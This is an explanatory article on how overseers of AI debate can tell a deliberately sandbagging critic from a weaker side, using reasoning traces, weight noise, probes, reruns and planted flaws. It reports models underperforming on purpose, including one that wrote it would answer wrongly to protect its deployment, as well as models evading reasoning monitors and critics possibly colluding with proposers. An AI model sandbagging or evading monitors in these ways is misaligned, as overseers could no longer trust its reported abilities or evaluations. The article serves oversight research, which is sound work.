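Reading transcripts helped in the practice game, where one sandbagger made obviously intentional errors. In the final game, Oak's repeated failures to use its tools were a real symptom of sandbagging, but the trusted model sometimes failed in similar ways, so the auditors could become only moderately more suspicious. An overseer reading a weak critique has the same problem and needs to know how often an honest critic of similar ability writes one like it.

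### When the reasoning names a flaw and the speech does not

Many current models reason in text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be shown to overseers but hidden from the opponent and judge. The most telling sign of withheld effort is when a critic writes a specific objection in its chain of thought, then leaves it out of its speech. This shows that the critic had the objection available in that debate, which a count of vague rebuttals cannot show.

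To look for this pattern, overseers can have one model list every flaw named in the reasoning and another list every flaw named in the speech. People then check the flaws that appear only in the first list, because there are several good reasons to leave one out:

- The critic considered the objection and found that it was mistaken.
- It had room for only one flaw and chose a more serious one.
- Its prompt asked only for errors that change the final answer, and this one does not.

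If the omitted flaw is real and there was space for it, overseers can add it to the speech and collect new votes from the judge. A large rise in the critic's vote share means that the critic left out a better argument it had already found. Unless the critic's reasoning states a motive, this result doesn't show why, since a critic trained to be agreeable might also notice an error and decide not to mention it.

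Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are underperforming on purpose. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, gave Mistral Large, an open model, school mathematics problems and encouraged it to do its best. A note among the files it read warned that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It then got a third of the problems wrong. It wrote in its reasoning that a right answer might endanger its deployment, so it would give a wrong one.

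Nobody appears to have measured how often a debater omits from its speech a flaw it identified while reasoning. The debaters studied by Brown and colleagues revealed their intentions, but they had been explicitly told to sandbag. Before adding those instructions, the researchers had fine-tuned the same model to reason convincingly to wrong answers without revealing any intention to do so, which suggests that reasoning that looks sincere does not prove effort.

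### How far can overseers trust the reasoning in 2026?

The evidence has become less reassuring over the past year. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks and found that they could not reliably control their own reasoning, even when told to. That made it seem unlikely that a model could keep a plan to sandbag out of its reasoning.

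Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected.

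These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but not how it usually behaves. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

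Other models have also escaped detection. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which leading models sandbagged undetected in 16 to 36% of cases, even though a monitor was checking their reasoning.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of critics that deliberately hide a flaw name it in their reasoning, while 5% of honest critics name a flaw in their reasoning but leave it out of their critique for lack of space. Finding a flaw in the reasoning that is missing from the critique then multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 12, and not finding one cuts them by more than half. If only 10% of sandbagging critics name the flaw, finding one doubles the odds and not finding one lowers them by about 5%, so a trace without one is almost no evidence that the critic is honest.

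Overseers still have a good reason to read debaters' reasoning. A critic must find the flaw in a complicated proof before it can decide to hide it, and it may have to do much of that work in text. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, overseers are more likely to catch a critic hiding a flaw that took effort to find than one hiding a flaw it noticed at once.

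Anyone using signs of withheld effort as a training signal should be careful, because penalising suspicious reasoning or clumsy concealment may only make it subtler. OpenAI says its results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Adding noise to the weights

One such method makes random changes to the model's weights and measures the effect on its score. The score normally falls. But if the model is suppressing an ability, small changes may disrupt the suppression without destroying the ability, and the score will then rise.

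Tice and colleagues tested this idea by adding random numbers to a model's weights. The numbers followed a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, which the researchers raised from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated the sweep with five random seeds and calculated an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b,

where b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is its best accuracy at any noise level.

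Because m is the best of roughly 500 noisy versions, luck alone can push the ratio φ above 1. Ratios for models doing their best ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. For models that the researchers had told to fail or locked with a password, they ranged from 1.18 to more than 10. The largest came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions, where noise raised accuracy about tenfold when the model was made to sandbag and by 3% when it was not. A simple classifier given only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy on models left out of its training.

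Adding noise also raised the score of Mistral Large, which had not been told to fail. Two noisy versions solved all 30 problems, up from about 20, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note about deployment. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million attempts, so luck is a poor explanation even after hundreds of tries. But this was one model on 30 problems, and the researchers had set up the incentive to fail.

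### Did the noise results hold up?

Later results were much weaker when sandbagging came from training instead of a prompt. After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.04 on other tasks. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped too much for an auditor to classify a single model with confidence. Noise often improved the sandbaggers' performance even after the password had unlocked them. The researchers concluded that noise could not separate deliberate underperformance from abilities that ordinary prompting had not brought out.

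The tests in *Exploration Hacking* were more encouraging because moderate noise raised the accuracy of a model trained to resist reinforcement learning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* found that the benefit of noise varied greatly, even among models that had only been told to fail. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

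| Model | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | +8.8 | +8.3 | +29.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +29.2 | +18.7 | +57.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +24.2 | +10.2 | +23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.4 | −6.4 | +5.8 |

An auditor relying on noise would probably have cleared GPT-OSS-20B on two of the three tests. In the same study, two password-locked Mistral models stayed at about 16% accuracy under noise but reached 50% or more when given the start of the answer.

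This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, whose password-locked models improved at least threefold. The difference may partly be because Tice and colleagues kept the best result from many noisy versions, while the newer study chose its settings on separate questions and averaged five trials. The best result is reasonable for raising an alarm, but the average better indicates how much ability an overseer can expect to recover.

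The newer study also tried a more targeted disturbance. It recorded the outputs of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, first with a prompt to answer correctly and then with a prompt to fail. Heads that normally worked in groups became less closely linked when the model failed on purpose. This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads.

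Switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised sandbagged accuracy, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the method needs a sample of honest behaviour for comparison. If a debater also holds back when asked to do its best, both recordings will be of a model holding back.

### Would noise work on a debater?

No one has published a test of noise injection on debaters. Redwood Research suggests disturbing models' internals to counter exploration hacking and names debaters and critics as an important case. Brown and colleagues list noise among possible mitigations, but neither group reports trying it.

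A test would add noise to the critic, leave the proposer and judge unchanged, and plot the critic's win rate against the noise level σ. The method may not carry over to debate, since most of the successful experiments used multiple-choice questions. Noise may also leave the critic unable to write a coherent objection before it disrupts any suppression of its abilities. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities.

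Noise could also raise the win rate of a critic that was not sandbagging. If noise weakened the critic's honesty training, the critic might attack sound answers that it would otherwise have conceded, and a fallible judge would accept some of those attacks. Overseers should therefore test the noisy critic on programs with planted flaws and count how many flaws it correctly identifies, as well as how many debates it wins.

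### Probes and the examples they learn from

A linear probe tries to read a model's state directly. As the model processes text, its internal activity at each layer forms a long list of numbers, h. The probe gives each number a weight and adds them up:

score = w · h + c.

Developers choose w and c so that the score is high on examples with one label and low on examples with the other. The probe takes little compute to run once trained, but it depends on those labelled examples.

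Taylor and colleagues trained their deception probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and then showing it true or false statements. They compared the probe scores on capability tests with those on ordinary conversations. Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests, had high probe scores on most of them, and these scores were lower when the password unlocked it.

The same probes gave many false alarms in response to two harmless habits, double negatives and repeated answer options, which the opposing team had trained into some models. Maple looked suspicious because the auditors had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. On Oak, the probe did not respond even when the auditors told the model to sandbag, so they had reason to ignore it.

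After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of sandbagging itself. They used data from a smaller trusted model, run with and without instructions to sandbag, because they had no examples on which the suspected models were certainly trying. The new probes were about as useful as the old ones. They reacted to Cedar on some tests, but missed its sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems and failed to catch Oak.

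Debate makes a deception probe harder to interpret. A debater assigned to defend a side it believes is false may trigger the probe even if it is working as hard as it can. The probe may also miss a critic that keeps quiet about a password leak, because the critic may say nothing false.

Better training examples would pair two speeches by one model for the same side of the same question, one made at full effort and one made while holding back. Overseers could get the weaker speech by asking for it, but a model that holds back on request may differ internally from one that does so for its own reasons.

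They could also train a probe to recognise whether the critic has noticed a flaw, using programs with and without planted bugs. If the probe's score were high but the critic's speech reported no bug, that would be similar to a reasoning trace that names a flaw the speech omits, except that the critic would not need to have written the flaw down. The planted bugs would have to resemble real ones, or the probe might learn to recognise only planted ones.

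Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if withholding is rare. Suppose debaters hide a flaw in 20 of 1,000 speeches, and the probe catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 67 speeches, 18 correctly and 49 wrongly.

No published study seems to have tested either kind of probe on debaters. The closest work is by Guan and Hou, who examined the internal representations of models trained in prover–estimator debate. They used PCA and t-SNE, two standard ways to simplify such data, to study why training had failed, not whether a model knew of an argument it had left out.

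## When a side loses, what shows that it was argued badly rather than being the weaker side?

Transcripts, private reasoning and probes can make overseers suspicious of a losing debater, but to test the suspicion, they have to rerun the debate with one thing changed. Suppose a critic claims that a payroll program has a bug, and loses. There are five possible explanations: a weaker side, lack of ability, ordinary low effort, sandbagging and judge error. They predict different results when overseers change the debater, the sides, the reward or the arguments.

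### Rerunning a lost debate

The simplest test is to have another capable model argue the losing critic's side. If the new critic wins much more often against the same opponent and judge, the side was not hopeless. The original critic may still have done its best, because the new one may be better at finding bugs. The test is more informative if the new critic is no more capable than the original, because greater skill then can't explain its success.

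Overseers can also make the two debaters swap sides. If the same debater loses again, it probably argued badly. If the same side loses again, that side may be weaker or the judge may be biased against it. This works only when the debaters are different models, because swapping two copies of one model changes nothing. It can also mislead when both models disbelieve the same side, since each may argue it weakly. In a proposer-critic debate, overseers can ask the proposer to attack its own answer while the critic defends it. If the proposer then finds a bug the critic missed, a model of the proposer's ability was capable of finding it.

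A third option is to rerun the debate with an explicit reward for the losing side. In a programming debate they published, Elasky and colleagues tell the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warn that it will lose if it disagrees with one the judge accepts. This gives the critic a reason to let doubtful programs pass. If overseers rewarded it only for exposing real flaws, they could see how much of its silence came from the instructions. A debater that sandbags to protect a flaw may ignore the new reward, so a lack of improvement does not rule out sandbagging.

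To plant a known flaw, overseers take an answer they know is right, introduce one mistake and confirm that the altered answer fails. They show the critic each version separately and count how often it names the planted mistake and how often it attacks the correct version. They need the second count because critics also invent flaws. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. The critic repeated its faulty trace even after the proposer pointed out the missing step.

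A critic that lacks ability should miss hard flaws more often than easy ones, so planting flaws of varying difficulty helps to identify lack of ability. Suppose a critic names 80% of the hard flaws in payroll programs but only 10% of the easy ones in password software. It may know little about security, or it may be holding back there, and asking it may not settle which. A critic might also recognise which flaws were planted and report only those. Mistakes that other models made naturally, on questions with known answers, would be harder to recognise as tests.

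Questions with known answers show whether the losing side deserved to lose, if those answers are right. Elasky and colleagues used AI reviewers to help audit BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. A critic that endorsed such a program would be recorded as having missed a flaw.

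A correct final answer can also hide a bad argument. In one of the same researchers' pilot debates on mathematics, the proposer reached the right number using an important claim it had not justified, and the critic accepted the claim without checking it. Anyone who scored the critic on the final answer alone would have counted this as a success.

The most direct test is to supply what the loser left out. A person or another model reads the debate and writes the best missing argument. Overseers check that it is valid, insert it into the losing speech, let the opponent reply, and collect new verdicts. As a control, they should repeat the test with a passage of the same length that adds nothing, because some judges favour longer speeches.

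A single argument can change the judge's verdict. In another of Elasky and colleagues' examples, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes added up to a required total. It wrongly accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. A judge that saw only the program worked through the sample inputs and approved it. After a critic stated the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, devised a test case that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

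### What the five explanations predict

The table shows what should happen to the losing debater, or to its side, under each explanation.

| Change | Weaker side | Lack of ability | Ordinary low effort | Sandbagging | Judge error | Explanations it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the debater | Side still loses | Side wins more if the new model is abler | Side wins more | Side wins more | Side still loses | Weaker side and judge error; lack of ability, low effort and sandbagging |
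| Swap sides between different models | Same side loses | Same debater loses | Same debater loses, unless both disbelieve the side | Same debater loses, unless both share an aim | Same side loses if the judge is biased against it | Weaker side and judge bias; lack of ability, low effort and sandbagging |
| Reward a win for that side | Little change | Little change | Debater wins more | Little change, unless it wants the reward | Little change | Weaker side, lack of ability, judge error and determined sandbagging |
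| Plant a known flaw | Critic names it | Critic misses it, especially if it is hard | Critic misses some, even easy ones | Critic misses it, or names it if it suspects a test | Critic names it but may lose | If missed: lack of ability, low effort and sandbagging. If named: weaker side and selective sandbagging |
| Use questions with known answers | Debater loses mainly on wrong sides | Debater often loses on right sides | Debater often loses on right sides | Debater often loses on right sides, unless it suspects a test | Debater argues right sides well but loses | Lack of ability, low effort and sandbagging |
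| Insert the best missing argument | Nobody finds a valid one | Side wins more | Side wins more | Side wins more | Side still loses | Lack of ability, low effort and sandbagging |

Overseers can narrow down the cause by combining these changes. Suppose a replacement of equal ability wins where the original critic lost, and the original critic also starts winning, with sound objections, once it is promised a reward for exposing flaws. Then the side could win, the judge could be persuaded, and the original critic had the ability. Ordinary low effort is the most likely explanation, but none of the six changes reveals a motive, and a sandbagger that wanted the reward would produce the same results.

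Judge error needs a separate check, which takes little effort because overseers can give a stored transcript to a new judge. Elasky and colleagues did this for 976 programming problems, replacing the judge with a larger model from the same family. They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. When the proposer argued without a critic, the larger judge raised the score from 0.692 to 0.805. With a critic, the score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837, so the smaller judge's weakness was probably not the main cause of the errors that remained in the debates. But the larger judge was the same model as the critic, so the two may have missed the same errors.

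In individual debates, the judge can clearly be at fault. One program from the study printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program printed. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and ruled for the proposer with 99% confidence. Another judge rejected a correct program that the proposer and critic had both approved, because the judge imagined a bug that an earlier line ruled out.

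### When did the critic lack the ability?

Most of the tests cannot separate lack of ability from low effort, so overseers need an independent estimate of the critic's ability. One way is to compare the critic with a judge who sees only the answer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped only where the critic was better than this judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table combines their results on programming problems and grid puzzles. The first two columns of percentages come from dividing their counts of critics' errors by the number of wrong or right answers.

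| Proposer and critic | Judge | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Right answers the critic rejected | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 1% | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 3% | +0.157 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 27% | 5% | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 53% | 4% | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 37% | 16% | −0.002 |

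The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 0.073 when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, mostly because the judge did better without a critic.

In the last two pairings, lack of ability could plausibly explain the critics' failures. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was better than its judge by less than one percentage point. Nobody had given either model a reason to hide flaws. The proposer and critic were also the same model, so every wrong answer came from a problem that the critic's own model had already got wrong. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not make a critic useful.

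The judges in these two pairings made matters worse. According to an AI reviewer, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. A critic with better arguments might have had little effect on this judge.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why overseers can't use this comparison to measure effort. Its critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers, much like the gpt-oss critic, but debate still helped because the judge was worse on its own. A critic could therefore hide many of the flaws it found and still improve the judge's verdicts.

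The comparison is also limited because Elasky and colleagues measured each critic's ability by whether it agreed or disagreed with the answer during the debate itself, so a critic that held back would look less able than it was. Overseers who suspect sandbagging need the best classification they can elicit, for example by training a copy of the critic on known answers, as the Google DeepMind researchers did.

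Overseers could also learn from how the critics missed flaws. In the pairings that the AI reviewer examined, 85 to 100% of the critics' wrong endorsements involved accepting the proposer's framing of the problem without checking it. These figures are uncertain because no person had checked a sample of the reviewer's labels. The critics may have been unable to think of an alternative framing, or they may not have looked for one. Overseers could find out by making the critic solve the problem before it sees the proposer's answer. If it then objects, it had the ability to find the flaw.

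### A two-part standard

A loss should count as badly argued only if both of these are true:

1. A better case was within this debater's reach.
2. That case would probably have changed the verdict.

To establish the first part, overseers need to get the missing argument, or an equally good one, from the same model without showing it that argument. They should also report the elicitation budget. An argument that only a stronger model can make does not meet this requirement.

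For the second part, let p be the fraction of fresh verdicts that the original speech wins, and p* the fraction that the improved speech wins after the opponent has replied. If the new argument never turns a win into a loss, then the share of lost verdicts that it would have changed is

(p* − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose the original speech wins 10% of fresh verdicts and the improved one wins 90%. The improved speech would have turned 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the losses into wins. If the figures are 40% and 55%, it would have turned only 0.15/0.6, or 25%, into wins. The improved speech would still win more often than not, but the original loss was mostly bad luck with the judge.

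One requirement concerns whether the critic held back, and the other concerns whether the verdict is reliable. If a critic had a better argument that no judge would have accepted, it held back without affecting the verdict. If the argument would have changed the verdict but the critic could not have made it, the verdict is unreliable, but the critic is not to blame.

### How American courts judge a bad defence

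American courts use a similar two-part test when a convicted defendant claims to have had a bad lawyer. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984; full text on Justia), the defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

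In that case, the lawyer represented a man who had confessed to three murders. The lawyer felt hopeless about the case, and did not request a psychiatric examination or look for character witnesses beyond the man's wife and mother. Fourteen friends, neighbours and relatives later said they would have testified. The Court found that the lawyer had made a reasonable choice, although it looks like low effort, because new evidence could have allowed the prosecution to bring in the man's criminal record and psychiatric evidence of its own. The Court also found no reasonable probability that the missing evidence would have changed the death sentence, so the claim failed both parts of the test.

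A debater may leave out an argument because it would invite a damaging reply. Overseers who add the missing argument to the debate must therefore let the opponent answer it, or they may mistake a sensible omission for bad arguing.

Courts judge a lawyer against professional norms, whereas the effort gap measures a debater against its own best performance. An incompetent lawyer who tries hard can therefore fail the legal test, and a brilliant debater that deliberately argues at an ordinary level could pass it.

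The Court also set a lower standard than "probably" for the second part. A defendant need only show that the errors raise enough doubt to undermine confidence in the outcome, not that they more likely than not changed it. The argument that would have changed 25% of losses might therefore be enough for a court. Overseers could use a lower standard when deciding whether to reopen a verdict, and the higher one when deciding whether a loss was badly argued.

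People who run AI debates have less reason than a court to presume that the advocate did well. The Court adopted a strong presumption of competence partly because frequent challenges would lead to second trials and discourage lawyers from taking cases. Rerunning an AI debate is cheap. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, with stored answers reused, their debates cost about six cents each with the larger Qwen models and $1.55 with Claude Opus. The Court's warning about hindsight still applies. A missing argument may look obvious once someone has pointed it out, so the debater must produce it unprompted.

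Courts assess harm by imagining a conscientious decision-maker without unusual habits. Overseers can do something similar by testing the improved speech on a second, more reliable judge. The Court also lets judges consider harm first and, if they find none, skip assessing the lawyer's performance, because the purpose is not to grade lawyers. Overseers can do the same when they only want to know whether a verdict stands, but they need to assess the debater's performance when deciding whether to trust the debater with other work.

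Courts presume harm when a defendant had no lawyer, or had one who represented conflicting interests in a way that affected the defence. The equivalents in debate would be a critic that offered no real criticism, or one that colluded with the proposer. In those cases, overseers should rerun the debate with another critic without waiting for proof that the verdict would change.

Justice Marshall, who dissented, wanted a new trial whenever a lawyer's work was inadequate, even without proof of harm. He pointed out that evidence of harm may be missing from the record because the lawyer was incompetent. The same problem arises whenever overseers judge a debate by its transcript.

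### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A side can also lose because listeners know its advocate was assigned to argue for it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group with people assigned to argue against it. Some of the assigned advocates were known to hold the view they argued for, some were known to reject it, and the views of others were unknown. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of assigned advocate.

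Advocates' disbelief in their assigned position cannot alone explain this result, because even advocates known to agree with their position did less well. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the solutions that followed the dissent, so their result does not show that the assigned advocates argued less well. Listeners may have discounted the arguments because they knew the advocates were playing a role.

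Assigned dissent can still be useful when group members also really disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly decided how to allocate money. Groups were less likely to persist with a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one of them played devil's advocate.

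Effort may matter as much as sincerity, though the source for this is practical advice rather than an experiment. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, recommends spending several days writing a case against a decision and then defending it under questioning. The interviewee considers this about as close to real dissent as an exercise can get.

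These findings concern people, and AI judges may react differently. Overseers can check by showing a judge the same speech twice, once saying that the debater was assigned its side and once saying that it chose the side. If the judge is less persuaded when the side is marked as assigned, part of the side's loss comes from how the judge treats assigned speakers, and more effort by the debater would not fix that. Elasky and colleagues avoided assigned sides by letting critics agree or disagree, which makes an objection more informative but does not guarantee that anyone makes the best case against the answer.

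### How many debates are enough?

As an illustration, suppose overseers expect a critic to win 30% of its debates at full effort, based on the best performance they could elicit, and they suspect that it ordinarily wins only 20%. They want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the two sets of debates are independent, each set needs

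n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

debates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. To detect a drop from 30% to 25%, they would need about 1,250 debates in each set, while a drop to 10% would take only about 60.

Running 580 debates would cost about $34 with the larger Qwen models or $900 with Claude Opus, based on the costs that Elasky and colleagues report. Judging the missing arguments by hand would probably cost much more.

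Overseers can run fewer debates by using the same questions in both sets, the one where the critic argues at full effort and the one where it argues as usual. Suppose the critic wins on 16% of questions in both sets, on another 14% only at full effort, and on 4% only when it argues as usual. Its win rates are still 30% and 20%, but about 135 questions, each debated twice, would be enough to detect the difference. Debating 29 questions ten times each is less reliable than debating 290 different questions, because a few unusual questions could sway the result.

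Even a large study can miss a modest effect. Elasky and colleagues used almost 1,000 problems in each programming pairing. In the two pairings where debate made no measurable difference, they could rule out improvements larger than about 0.03 to 0.05 in macro-F1, but not smaller ones.

A single loss is almost no evidence of low effort. Suppose a critic wins 30% of its debates at full effort and 20% when it holds back. It then loses 70% of debates at full effort and 80% when holding back, so one loss multiplies the odds of low effort by only 8/7. Overseers who thought there was a 10% chance that the critic was holding back should raise that to about 11%.

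A single debate can prove much more if the debater knew a decisive argument and left it out. Suppose the critic identifies an input that crashes the program in its private reasoning, overseers confirm the crash, and adding one sentence about it to the speech turns nine out of ten losses into wins. That debate meets both parts of the standard without statistics on other debates, though it doesn't show how often the critic leaves out such arguments.

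### When no available model can make the missing argument

The hardest case is a strong argument that neither the debater under test nor any other available model can make. A replacement critic will lose too, a larger reward will change nothing, and the third party will have no argument to insert. Overseers will see the same results as if the losing side were weaker. A sandbagger that is more capable than every other model can produce these results by withholding the argument in every test.

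Using similar models makes the problem worse. In each of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the proposer, critic and judge came from one family of models, so all three might miss the same kind of flaw. Bringing in models from other developers would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help if no current model can make the argument.

Planted flaws can test a critic somewhat beyond the overseers' own ability, because introducing a mistake is often easier than finding one. For example, a person can alter one step in a long computer-checked proof and confirm that the proof now fails, even if they couldn't spot the same change in someone else's work. A critic that finds such flaws can do more than its overseers, but if it misses them, overseers still don't know whether it lacks the ability or is holding back. They can also plant only the kinds of mistake they think of.

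Overseers can also store the debate and a copy of the debater, then revisit the debate later. A newer model may find the missing argument, or an event may settle the question, such as a program failing or an experiment not replicating. The overseers could then give the old debater a series of hints, from the general area of the flaw to a full explanation. If it makes the argument after a slight hint, it was probably close to being able to find the argument unaided. If it cannot follow the full explanation, it probably lacked the ability, unless it is still sandbagging.

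Until then, overseers cannot show that the losing side was argued badly, but they also have no good grounds for concluding that the winning side was right. They can record that the winning answer survived every objection the available models produced. If acting on a wrong answer would be dangerous, they need evidence from outside the debate.
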